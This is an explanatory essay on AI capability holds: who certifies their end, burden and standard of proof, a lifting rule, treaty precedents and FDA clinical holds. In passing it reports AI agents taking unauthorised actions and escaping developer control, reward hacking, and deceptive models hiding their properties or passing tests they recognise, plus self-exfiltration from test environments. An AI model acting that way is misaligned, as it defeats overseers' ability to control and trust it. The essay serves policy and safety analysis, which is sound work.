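# Who decides that a hold on AI capability can end, and who must prove what

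## What is a capability hold, and what does certifying its end involve?

A capability hold is a deliberate stop on training or using AI systems above a set level of capability, intended to last until stated conditions are met. Weaker systems stay in use during the hold. A hold differs from a permanent ban because it is expected to end. A government could impose one by law, several governments could agree on one by treaty, and a company can impose one on itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused parts of its AI work in 2026 after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests, and had resumed most of that work by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In public debate, a hold is also called a pause, halt, moratorium or "pacing".

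The set level is usually at or near the frontier. A frontier model is about as capable as any that exists at the time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximise some reward (Fortune, 2026). Sometimes the model gets the reward in a way its trainers didn't intend, such as by cheating on a test. Alignment is the work of closing such gaps between what trainers intend and what a model does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", which leaves out an AI's goals and values because scientists largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have.

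Nobody yet has a dependable method for it. Meanwhile, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the companies are passing more and more of their own research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Misaligned agents could then train and test their own successors.

A hold also needs a practical mechanism. The simplest one in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is to make companies spend all their computing power on serving existing models to outside customers, which leaves none for training new ones. Another is to cap the computing power that anyone may use for a training run. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes such a cap and warns that it does not freeze capability, because better data and algorithms keep improving what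 a given amount of computing can produce. A compute cap therefore only approximates a capability hold, and somebody has to keep checking how much capability has risen under it.

### Where to stop, and why there

People who want a hold mostly want it to give alignment researchers more time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that in some realistic scenarios, all of humanity ends up dead or disempowered unless developers hold back enough to provide that time. This doesn't settle the capability level at which to stop. An early stop leaves researchers with only modest AI tools, while a late one may leave them with tools that are too dangerous to work with.

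The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, calls the region in between a "sweet spot". AI systems there can radically improve safety work, if people can get them to do it, but cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. Carlsmith argues that if the world can exercise only limited restraint, it should do so here, because AI can then do much of the research in the extra time. AI Futures Project also thinks that slowing down late, when the systems are smarter and the risk is higher, is more valuable than slowing down early.

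The same group, AI Futures Project, built a scenario around this idea in *AI 2040* and recommends it as Plan A. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they raise a shared ceiling on capability through the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of top human geniuses, and they plan to have those systems work on alignment for the next ten years or so.

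Part of the sweet spot may already be here. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gave Claude-powered agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing. However, humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and much alignment research has no comparable score. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

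It is harder to tell whether today's systems also lack dangerous options. Pistillo and colleagues classify the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control as "bounded", meaning that such events can do great damage but people can still contain them, potentially at great cost.

Some people who want a hold don't want to wait for the sweet spot. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that AI at that level would be worth so much money that industry would fight any stop. Systems able to speed up safety research would also speed up capability research, probably by more, because capability gains are easier to measure. Secret projects would be harder to catch once one person with a good model could do the work of a team of specialists. The essay also allows that job losses might turn the public against AI strongly enough to force a pause. Carlsmith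 concedes some of this. He accepts that restraint may not be a fixed budget, since early practice could make later holds easier, and he thinks people are right to distrust anyone who promises to stop at the last second.

It is hard to say which side has the stronger argument about timing, but this hardly matters for the question of who decides. A hold in the sweet spot would put whoever certifies its end under enormous commercial pressure, with little room for error.

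### Relaxing a hold and ending it

Finke distinguishes two kinds of condition for "lifting" a hold. Meeting a relaxation condition raises the limit, while meeting a termination condition ends the agreement definitively. Every termination condition is also a relaxation condition, because raising a compute cap far enough is the same as abolishing it, but most relaxations don't end the agreement. Finke envisions a series of gradual increases in the limit.

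If the limit is raised in steps, the certifier judges only systems somewhat above the current limit each time, and can learn from one decision before making the next, rather than ruling once and for all on whether advanced AI is safe. But enough small increases amount to ending the hold, even if nobody chose to end it, so the rules need to state at what point an increase counts as the end.

### The five steps

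Certification is the formal finding, by a body entitled to make it, that a hold's exit conditions have been met. Ending a hold takes five steps, and a different body can be responsible for each.

A legislature, the parties to a treaty or the company that imposed the hold could write the exit conditions; Finke would have a new organisation propose them during a fixed first period. Vaguer wording gives more power to whoever judges whether the conditions are met. One proposal that Finke cites, by Scher and colleagues, calls for an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Whoever declares that a consensus exists would in effect control the hold. A numerical test score leaves a reviewer much less to decide, but companies can train towards a score, and Finke finds that conditions that are easy to verify generally track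 the real risk less accurately.

The developer, which has the models, records and staff, will usually then produce the evidence. It may present this as a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). AI systems already do some of this work. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents generate the data and environments for testing other models, then summarise and filter the findings. A certifier could easily be reading evidence partly produced by the same kind of system being judged.

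The third step is review, and the reviewer need not have any power over the hold. AI Futures Project separates the choice of whose authority the limit rests on from the choice of who does the auditing. It lists possible auditors, including independent third parties, a government agency, representatives of rival companies, whistleblowers and the public. In its most ambitious proposal, several outside assessors with employee-level access each estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period. The government then enforces a ceiling on the weighted average of their estimates, such as a 1% existential risk per month. Under a design like that, the reviewers' estimates would nearly determine the decision.

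Elsewhere the decision is a separate, fourth step, in which a person or body with the power to end the hold finds that the conditions for ending it are met. The decider may or may not be bound by the reviewers' advice. According to Pistillo and colleagues, senior staff and safety committees still make the consequential go/no-go decisions inside AI companies, though companies may soon begin handing some of these to AI agents as well.

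Last, someone must be able to contest or reverse the decision. Developers will want to appeal rejections, and members of the public may want to appeal approvals. Reimposing a hold is a separate power and harder to use, because a later order can forbid the use of a trained model but cannot erase the knowledge of how to build one. AI Futures Project adds that if an international agreement keeps computing power out of AI development and then dissolves, that computing power could drive very fast progress, leaving little time to impose a new hold.

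If somebody in this chain doesn't act, the outcome depends on the default set by the rules. For example, the commission that should decide may deadlock after the developer files its evidence and the reviewers ask for more. A hold that continues by default would then stay in place although nobody has found the systems dangerous, while one that lapses by default would let training resume although nobody has found them safe.

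Finke considers agreements that end by default and agreements that continue by default. An agreement with a fixed time limit lapses unless the parties vote to extend it, and developers who expect no extension can spend the time preparing to race ahead. An agreement with no exit clause generally continues until all the parties consent to end it, possibly long after the danger has passed. Plan A leans towards continuation. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the pause may go on indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. OpenAI uses a default on a much smaller scale. Fortune reports that the company's new monitoring tools alert safety staff to worrying model activity and trigger an automatic pause if the alert remains unresolved after 30 minutes. In every case, those who prefer the default outcome can get it by delaying a decision, without having to win the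 argument.

### Burden and standard of proof

Suppose a woman believes that her neighbour took her bicycle, and she sues him for its value. She carries the burden of proof, so she has to produce evidence, and she loses if it doesn't persuade the judge. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. In an ordinary civil case in England or the United States, she has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. If the state prosecutes the neighbour for theft instead, the prosecutor carries the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so evidence that would be enough for the woman to win her lawsuit may not be enough to convict him.

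A dispute over a capability hold concerns a system that a developer wants to build. When the evidence is weak, the hold stays in place if the developer carries the burden of proof and ends if the regulator does. Evidence about systems that nobody has built yet is likely to be weak, so the choice of who carries the burden may decide many cases before anyone looks at the details.

A standard of proof sets how sure assessors must be that the true risk is below a given limit. AI Futures Project's figure of 1% per month is a limit on how much danger a company may create, not a standard of proof, though the two are easy to confuse.

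The burden of proof matters when somebody decides whether to end a hold, and the default determines what happens if nobody decides, so the two can also favor opposite outcomes. For example, a hold might let developers out early if they prove safety, but expire after five years unless governments renew it. A developer with a poor case would do best to wait for the hold to expire rather than try to prove safety.

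### Treaties without exit criteria

Most work on limiting AI has focused on the limits themselves, with little on how they should end. Finke looked for precedents in eight treaties or treaty regimes, covering nuclear weapons, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit clauses are mainly for a country that wants to leave before the goal is met.

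START, the 1991 arms-reduction treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, had a 15-year term and let either side withdraw over "extraordinary events" on six months' notice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any party end it after a minimum term by giving two years' notice, without giving a reason. The Biological Weapons Convention has no time limit. Even a withdrawal can remain in dispute when the parties do not accept a common judge. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still do not recognise its departure.

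People who ban germ weapons hope the ban will last forever, so they have little reason to write down when it should end. Eight treaties can show only that negotiators on AI would have few examples of exit criteria to copy, not that such criteria fail. This shortage matters more for AI than it did for germ weapons, because most proposals to limit AI development foresee an end to the limits. Finke reports that some people see the lack of consensus on how to reach that end as a barrier to any agreement.

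Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but it proposed no exit condition and named no adjudicator. It gave much more space to how laboratories could verify that their rivals had stopped. Anthropic also did not write that the parties must settle these terms in advance. A trigger is of little use unless they agree on it beforehand, and the essay mentions laboratories "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", but under that wording they could still settle the terms for resuming later.

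## Who should bear the burden of proof, and how strong must the proof be?

The evidence on whether to end a capability hold will probably be incomplete. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, illustrates how much the wording of the verdict then matters. "The AI companies can't argue for safety" sounds like a reason to pause, while "there's no compelling evidence for risks" sounds like a reason to go ahead. Both statements can be true of the same system at the same time, so the burden of proof determines which one decides whether the hold ends.

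### Three ways to allocate the burden

If developers bear the burden of proof, a company must show that the systems it wants to build are safe enough. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes this as the rule in high-risk industries with mature risk management.

If the regulator bears the burden of proof, it must defend the hold by showing that the systems are dangerous. Some AI testing has worked this way informally. The forum essay *Shifting the burden of proof* criticizes some people who work on tests of AI models for treating a model as safe unless testers find something wrong. Its example is the view that companies should be free to release any model if ARC Evals, an outside testing group now called METR, finds nothing wrong with it.

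Mixed rules split the burden of proof between the developer and the regulator. A law might presume that any system above the set level is unsafe but let the developer rebut the presumption, perhaps with fairly modest evidence. It might also presume that a system is safe if it closely resembles an approved one, unless the regulator shows otherwise. The burden can also shift partway through a case. The regulator might first have to show that a system can break out of its test environment, and the developer would then have to show that its safeguards can contain the system.

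In online debates about pausing AI, some people would split the burden of proof. They think that critics had to show that AI could be dangerous in principle and have done so, and that each developer must now show that its own system is safe in practice. Others answer that a general pause requires more, because developers would have to show that advanced AI as such can be safe. The difference is small if a developer can get an exemption with evidence about a single system, but large if the hold can end only for everyone at once. In that case, a developer that pays for the evidence also frees its competitors, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay.

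### When is lifting worth the risk?

Suppose that a regulator must decide today whether to lift a hold. Let q be the probability that the systems it blocks are unsafe. L is the loss from a mistaken lifting, and D is the loss from a mistaken continuation. Lifting the hold has an expected loss of qL, because the loss occurs only if the systems are unsafe. Continuing it has an expected loss of (1 − q)D. Lifting is therefore better when

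qL < (1 − q)D, which is the same as q < D/(D + L).

If lifting the hold by mistake is 99 times as bad as continuing it by mistake, then L = 99D and the threshold is 1%. The regulator should lift the hold only if it is more than 99% sure that the systems are safe.

A ratio of 99 is low if the danger is human extinction. About 8 billion people are alive, so L = 99D would mean that a needless delay causes about 80 million deaths, more than occur worldwide in a year. If the delay caused one million deaths instead, L would be about 8,000 times D, and the threshold would fall to roughly 0.01%. The threshold would be much higher for an accident that did great damage but left nearly everyone alive.

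Now suppose the regulator starts with q = 20%. The odds that the systems are safe are then 4 to 1, and they have to reach 99 to 1. Evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the systems are safe than if they are unsafe. The developer therefore needs a ratio of 99/4, or about 25. If every safe system would pass a certain test, a pass is strong enough only if at most about 4% of unsafe systems would pass too. Two tests with a ratio of 5 each would also be enough, provided that they don't share a weakness, such as a model recognising both as tests and behaving well for that reason.

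The strength of evidence needed varies a lot with the assumptions:

| How bad a mistaken lifting is | Lift when q is below | Ratio needed from q = 5% | Ratio needed from q = 20% | Ratio needed from q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times a mistaken continuation | 10% | none | 2.25 | 9 |
| 99 times | 1% | about 5 | about 25 | 99 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | about 53 | about 250 | 999 |

So a body that starts at 50% needs evidence four times as strong as one that starts at 20%. Informed people disagree about the starting figure by more than that, so whose estimate the body uses may matter as much as the tests.

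Suppose that the developer's evidence has a likelihood ratio of only 5. The odds of safety rise to 20 to 1, and q, the probability that the systems are unsafe, falls from 20% to just under 5%. A developer that must show a 99% probability of safety would fail. A regulator that must show that the systems are more likely unsafe than safe would also fail, by a wide margin, because it would have needed evidence more than four times as likely if the systems are unsafe as if they are safe. Whenever q ends up between 1% and 50%, neither side can prove its case, and whether the hold ends depends only on who bears the burden of proof.

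Putting the burden on the regulator isn't always lenient, though. If the regulator only had to show that q is above 1%, it would win this case without running any tests, because q starts at 20%. The effect of a law on AI holds therefore depends on the standard of proof as well as on who bears the burden.

The lifting rule also treats the decision as final. In practice a regulator can extend the hold for a year and look again, so D is only what is lost by waiting another year, while L may be a permanent loss. This lowers the threshold each time the question comes up. It also makes the total delay easy to overlook, since twenty sensible one-year extensions add up to twenty years.

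A burden of proof matters because people disagree about the values of q, L and D, and because it affects who looks for evidence. A regulator that knew the values could apply the rule by comparing them, without any burden of proof.

### Who gathers the evidence, and who stops

The economics paper *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models approval as a game in which a company pays for research to persuade a regulator to approve its product. The company gains from approval whether the product is good or bad, but the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Results arrive gradually, and both sides see them. The company stops when the results are good enough to win approval, or when they are so bad that further research isn't worth the cost. Because the company always has to persuade the regulator, the model compares different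 forms of the developer's burden.

In the simplest form, the company may apply only once and the regulator must answer immediately. The company then stops its research as soon as the regulator is willing to approve. Henry and Ottaviani call this point the "myopic cutoff", and it equals D/(D + L). In the example above, an AI developer would stop testing as soon as q reached 1%. The regulator gains nothing on average, because at the threshold approving is exactly as good as refusing.

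If the regulator can send the company back for more research, it will demand more evidence than the myopic cutoff requires, since it benefits from the results without paying for them. The company expects this, so it abandons doubtful products sooner. The regulator would do better to commit in advance to a slightly lower standard, because the company would then continue its research for longer. The company would gain too. Henry and Ottaviani associate the open-ended arrangement with the American drug law of 1938 and the advance standard with the 1962 amendments.

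Developers will do more of the research if they know how much evidence is enough, which is a reason to write the exit conditions for a capability hold before they begin to gather it.

Another result is that the better rule depends on the cost of research and delay. If research is free and delay costs nothing, an advance standard leads to no errors, while the one-application rule lets too many bad products through. But if research or delay is expensive enough, the one-application rule is better for society as a whole, counting the company's profits and costs as well as the regulator's interests. The regulator ignores those profits and costs, so it demands too much evidence, and companies give up too early on products that might have turned out well.

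AI developers could cite this in their favour. However, the model assumes that all research results are public, or at least that the company can disclose them verifiably and the regulator knows how long the research lasted. An AI company that chooses which tests to run and which to mention has far more control over the evidence than the model allows for.

A strict standard also discourages companies with bad products from applying. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, considers companies that already know whether their product is good. Each must pay for a trial before it can apply, and a bad product may still pass by luck. A company with a bad product will pay for a trial if its chance of passing, multiplied by its gain from approval, exceeds the cost. The regulator can therefore deter such companies by keeping that chance below the cost of the trial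 divided by the gain from approval. If the trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $500 million, the chance must be below 10%. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts this limit at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large late-stage trial of a new drug.

*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) gives the same guideline and adds that a company's decision to pay for a trial is evidence of what it privately believes. This evidence is weak when trials are cheap compared with the potential reward, because even a pessimistic company would run one.

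Safety tests for AI may well be cheap in this sense. Suppose that a set of tests costs $10 million and permission to build a new frontier model is worth $5 billion to its developer. The cost would deter a developer with an unsafe system only if the system had less than a 0.2% chance of passing. A regulator without a test that accurate could deter such developers with a large application fee instead.

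Screening works only on companies that suspect something is wrong, such as a developer that has seen alarming results and hopes the regulator won't find them. Tetenov extends the result to applicants who are unsure about their product, but only if they judge their own chances sensibly. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believed its system was safe would still pay for the tests and apply. This could be the usual case with misaligned AI, because developers can't reliably tell whether a model is aligned.

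Tetenov also points out that a regulator never sees the applicants it has deterred. If every system approved under a hold turned out to be safe, people would start to call the approval process needlessly strict, even though its strictness might be why nobody submitted less safe ones.

### Why the developer might carry it

Developers know the most about their own systems. *Shifting the burden of proof* predicts that outside auditors will have fewer resources, less expertise and less access to the newest models than the companies. If the regulator carries the burden, a company can win by not looking for dangers or not reporting those it finds. If the developer carries it, missing evidence counts against the company. Redwood Research agrees that the burden should be on developers.

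The profit motive is another reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. The formal models assume that a company wants approval even for a bad product. That is not quite right for AI, because a catastrophe could kill the company's own staff and shareholders. Still, a developer that goes ahead collects much of the profit and bears only a small share of the risk, so it will accept some gambles that the rest of the world would refuse.

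The risk of irreversible harm is another reason to require proof in advance, because the usual alternative is to let companies go ahead and deal with mistakes afterwards. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) compares advance approval with later withdrawal and with legal liability. It recommends liability for discouraging excessive experiments when an activity brings only small benefits to others. But a regulator cannot withdraw an AI model that thieves have already copied, and a large enough disaster may leave nobody to sue.

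*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies a problem closer to that of a capability hold. In its model, further information about the harm arrives only once a company has gone ahead, and undoing the activity is then costly. AI has the same difficulty, because the most informative way to learn about a new system is to build it. When building a system is nearly impossible to undo, the information comes too late to be much use, so more depends on what the developer can show beforehand.

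*Shifting the burden of proof* also argues that an AI model might have reasons to hide its undesirable properties, and that tests good enough to catch all of them may never exist. If a deceptive model would also produce a clean result, the likelihood ratio in the lifting rule is close to 1, so the result is weak evidence. If the regulator bore the burden of proof, that result would still end the hold. I think this is the best of the arguments if such deception is likely, but many people don't accept that it is.

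### The case against it

Critics of putting the burden of proof on developers object first that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. Requiring literal proof would in effect ban advanced AI permanently. Under a looser standard, developers might submit thousands of pages that have little to do with the danger, or prove something narrow and irrelevant, such as that a model never produces a racial slur.

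Paperwork on that scale would also favour incumbents. A large company can afford a compliance department, but a new one may not be able to, even if its system is safer. Tetenov's screen makes this worse, because a fee high enough to deter a rich company with a bad system will also shut out a poor company with a good one. A regulator could reduce the problem by scaling the fee to the applicant's expected profit, though it would have to estimate that profit.

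Delay can also lead to deaths. Critics of American drug regulation have long complained that it keeps safe and effective medicines from patients, and advanced AI might speed up medical research. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a needless hold of 13 or 14 years would result in about 80 million preventable deaths, which is the value of D in the extinction example above. So a threshold of 1% already accounts for a very harmful delay. Someone who expects more from AI, or a longer hold, should accept a higher threshold. This is a reason for a more lenient standard, but the developer could still have to meet it.

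Others object that AI's critics want it treated differently from earlier technologies and should first explain why. Societies have usually let inventors go ahead and imposed controls once they saw the harm, as with asbestos, leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT. Even American drug companies did not have to show that their products were safe until 1938.

The demand is fair, but the examples are odd choices, because in each one, waiting for visible harm meant that many people were hurt. They also involve damage that humanity could survive and learn from. Those who would put the burden on developers add that builders already have to certify houses and bridges. But those rules grew out of long experience, which nobody has with AI systems more capable than today's. That lack of experience makes it harder both for developers to show safety and for regulators to show danger, so it favours neither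 side without considering how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Evidence instead of proof

People usually answer the charge of a hidden ban by saying that developers need evidence, not proof, and some therefore prefer the term "burden of evidence". The lifting rule supports them, because a developer can meet its 1% threshold while real doubt remains.

This answers only part of the objection. If the best available tests had a combined likelihood ratio of 5, no developer starting from q = 20% could reach the threshold, and the hold would be a ban in practice until the tests improved. Anyone who accepts the figures for q, L and D should accept that result. *Shifting the burden of proof* acknowledges that there were no concrete answers yet on what evidence would establish safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Its one example of such evidence, a full or nearly full understanding of how a model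 makes decisions, is very demanding.

Redwood Research worries about a different failure, in which developers formally meet the burden of proof without showing that their models are safe. It expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, because researchers who have to argue that a model is safe have less reason to look for signs that it isn't. It would have companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence on both sides, and have outside experts review them. A developer could still write a safety case for the report, where others would criticise it. The developer would still bear the burden of proof, but its own argument would not be the main record of the facts.

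### Precaution and "provably safe" AI

Under the precautionary principle, governments should act against serious risks before anyone has fully established them. Its strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong form as "literally paralyzing", because inaction creates risks too, and a principle that forbids all risky steps forbids every step. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, but denies that this rescues the principle.

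Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden is valuable because it makes firms research the dangers of their products before harm occurs, and that it doesn't require eliminating all risk or ignoring trade-offs. This position is closer to Sunstein's than it looks, because his objection defeats any rule that counts L and leaves out D, but the lifting rule counts both. A regulator can apply that rule while the developer carries the burden of proof.

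The objection does apply to the strictest proposals for AI. PauseAI (2024), a proposal from a group that campaigns for a global pause, would allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety "can be guaranteed". Frontier models passed that level long ago. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, the group would never allow such training. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* would end the pause when "building provably safe AI becomes possible".

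Read literally, this sets the threshold for q at zero. That would be right only if needless delay did no harm or mistakenly lifting the hold were infinitely bad. No finite likelihood ratio can bring q down from 20% to zero. PauseAI doesn't seem to think delay is harmless. It writes that the risks have to be balanced against the downsides of pausing, and it takes seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that a pause might become permanent, leaving humanity without AI's help against other dangers. Its remedy is to state clearly when development should resume, but a clear condition does not help much if nobody can meet it.

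PauseAI also gives a looser condition, which is a broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. Experts could reach the technical consensus without a proof, but the public might still disagree. Many people in many countries consider genetically modified food unsafe, for example, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe.

An unreachable standard would also discourage companies from doing the research needed to meet it. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a company that sees too little chance of approval does no research. Developers under a "provably safe" condition would have little commercial reason to pay for safety work, so governments or charities would have to fund most of it.

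## How does drug regulation decide when a product or a halted trial may go ahead?

From 1938, a company in the United States could sell a new drug after a set period unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Since 1962, it has needed the FDA's approval first. The FDA can also stop a drug trial and decide when it may resume, which is the closest existing precedent for ending a capability hold.

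### The 1938 and 1962 laws

Under the 1938 law, a company applied to the FDA with evidence that its drug was safe. Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA rejected it. The FDA could extend this period to at most 180 days after filing. The company already carried the burden of proof, because the FDA could reject an application that failed to show safety. But the default favoured the company, which could sell the drug if the FDA did not act in time.

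The sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, was nearly approved in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked it because its maker had not tested it adequately. Seidman attributes this to luck and to a dedication that no system should count on. At the time, the law let companies supply unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. About 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way, and about 20,000 patients took the drug. Although it was not on sale, American women who had taken these research tablets early in pregnancy gave birth to ten deformed babies.

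In 1962 Congress removed the time limit, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Companies also have to show that a drug works, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which they pay for themselves. Applications also became much longer. According to Seidman, the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and slightly more than 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

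The 1962 law also brought trials under FDA control, but something like the old default still applies to them. A company must send the FDA its plan before testing a drug on people, and may begin 30 days later unless the FDA stops it. A sale, by contrast, needs the FDA's approval. Letting trials start without approval is reasonable for most drugs, since an early trial exposes few people and the FDA can halt it after it begins.

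### The clinical hold

*Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the FDA issue a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one in progress.

The FDA needs a reason from a fixed list. It can stop a Phase 1 trial, in which people take the drug for the first time, if:

- the participants face an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury";
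- the doctors running the trial aren't qualified;
- the brochure that informs those doctors about the drug is misleading or leaves out something important;
- the application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks.

The list also covers excluding men or women from a trial of a drug for a life-threatening disease merely because they could have children. The FDA can stop later, larger trials for any of these reasons, or because the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". The FDA issued the rule in 1987 in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, where it explained that this wording deliberately puts a "substantial burden" on the agency so that it won't halt trials over trivial or easily corrected flaws.

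Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, the company or researcher responsible for the trial, before imposing a hold. If that fails, the head of the FDA division reviewing the drug can impose the hold by telephone. The FDA must identify the studies it is stopping and briefly explain why, then send a written explanation within 30 days. One commenter on the 1987 rule asked for 48 hours' notice of safety holds, and another wanted holds that didn't concern patients' safety or rights to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA refused because its reviewers have so little time to decide whether a trial should start or continue.

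During the hold, the sponsor can't give the drug to anyone new. Patients already taking it should stop, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A hold can also cover only part of a trial. If only one of six doctors is unqualified, for example, the FDA would ordinarily stop only that doctor's part.

To get the hold lifted, the sponsor must reply in writing to every problem the FDA has identified. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples, such as animal studies that don't support the planned dose and impurities that might endanger health. Once the FDA receives a complete response, it has 30 calendar days to decide whether to lift the hold, and must give its reasons. The FDA first committed to this deadline on its own, and it reports that Congress then wrote the deadline into law in the Modernization Act of 1997.

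If the FDA misses the deadline, it breaks the law, but the trial still can't resume. Under the rule, the sponsor must wait until the FDA notifies it that the hold is over. The FDA's time to answer also starts only when the sponsor's response is complete, so an argument about a missing document can add weeks.

A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. The FDA once tried a formal appeals process but abandoned it, partly because sponsors rarely used it successfully. It replaced the process with an ombudsman for procedural complaints, informal talks about scientific disputes and more use of outside scientists. If every trial of a drug remains on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive and, after five inactive years, terminate it.

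### Who has to prove what during a hold

The FDA must find that one of the listed reasons applies before it can impose a hold. The burden of proof then shifts to the sponsor, which must correct the problem or otherwise satisfy the FDA that the trial can proceed.

The FDA can stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous, because missing information is one of the reasons for a hold. But the FDA must name what is missing, so the sponsor knows what to supply.

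An AI regulator could copy this. Suppose it stopped a training run because the developer couldn't detect a model copying itself out of its test environment. The regulator would have to state that reason in writing, and the developer could then build a detector and apply to resume. If the regulator later thought of a different danger, it could impose a second hold but would have to justify it separately.

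The procedure would work better for a hold that allowed exemptions for individual systems than for one that could end only for everyone at once, because with exemptions the regulator could tell each applicant what its plan lacked.

The head of the FDA division that imposed a hold on a drug trial usually decides whether to lift it. This is quick because the division already knows the drug, but the sponsor has to persuade the same office that ruled against it. A government that expected frequent disputes over AI holds could have one office make the first decision and another hear appeals.

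### Advisory committees and aducanumab

The FDA often consults committees of outside experts before deciding whether to approve a drug. Seidman says it does this because it wanted "a lot of reasonable people" to contribute to decisions it couldn't reduce to a calculation, and because it wanted to share the blame. One official told him that the responsibility was too heavy for a government agency to bear alone. The committees vote on the FDA's questions, but the FDA doesn't have to follow their votes.

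The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how little such a vote can matter. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. When more data came in, a high dose seemed to have slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. Biogen applied for approval anyway, and the FDA took the application to its committee on neurological drugs in November 2020.

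The FDA asked the committee whether the successful trial, on its own, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The FDA also asked whether that trial could reasonably serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, given all the other evidence. Nobody voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through accelerated approval, a route for drugs against serious diseases that relies on a measure "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that many scientists believe contribute to Alzheimer's disease. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on this route, so the committee had answered a different question from the one on which the FDA based its decision.

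Three committee members resigned in protest, and European regulators refused to approve the drug. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for it only for patients in clinical trials, which eliminated most of its market. A congressional investigation found that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen. Congress also gave the FDA clearer power to require that a follow-up trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

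The FDA's reasoning about plaques was plausible. Lecanemab, a similar drug that also clears plaques, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial in 2022. But the FDA couldn't have known this in June 2021, and the approval damaged trust in its process whether or not the reasoning was correct.

A body that certified the end of a capability hold could easily do the same. Its advisers might find that a developer had not shown its system to be controllable, and the body might then lift the hold because the system had scored well on a related measure. A rule could require the body to consult its advisers again whenever it changed the standard, and to publish its reasons whenever it overruled them. Medicare could also limit the use of aducanumab by refusing to pay for it. Nobody has an equivalent veto over an AI training run, because a dangerous system can do harm without any customers.

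### Is the FDA too strict?

The economist Peltzman (1973) made the best-known criticism of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single formula that nobody has marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

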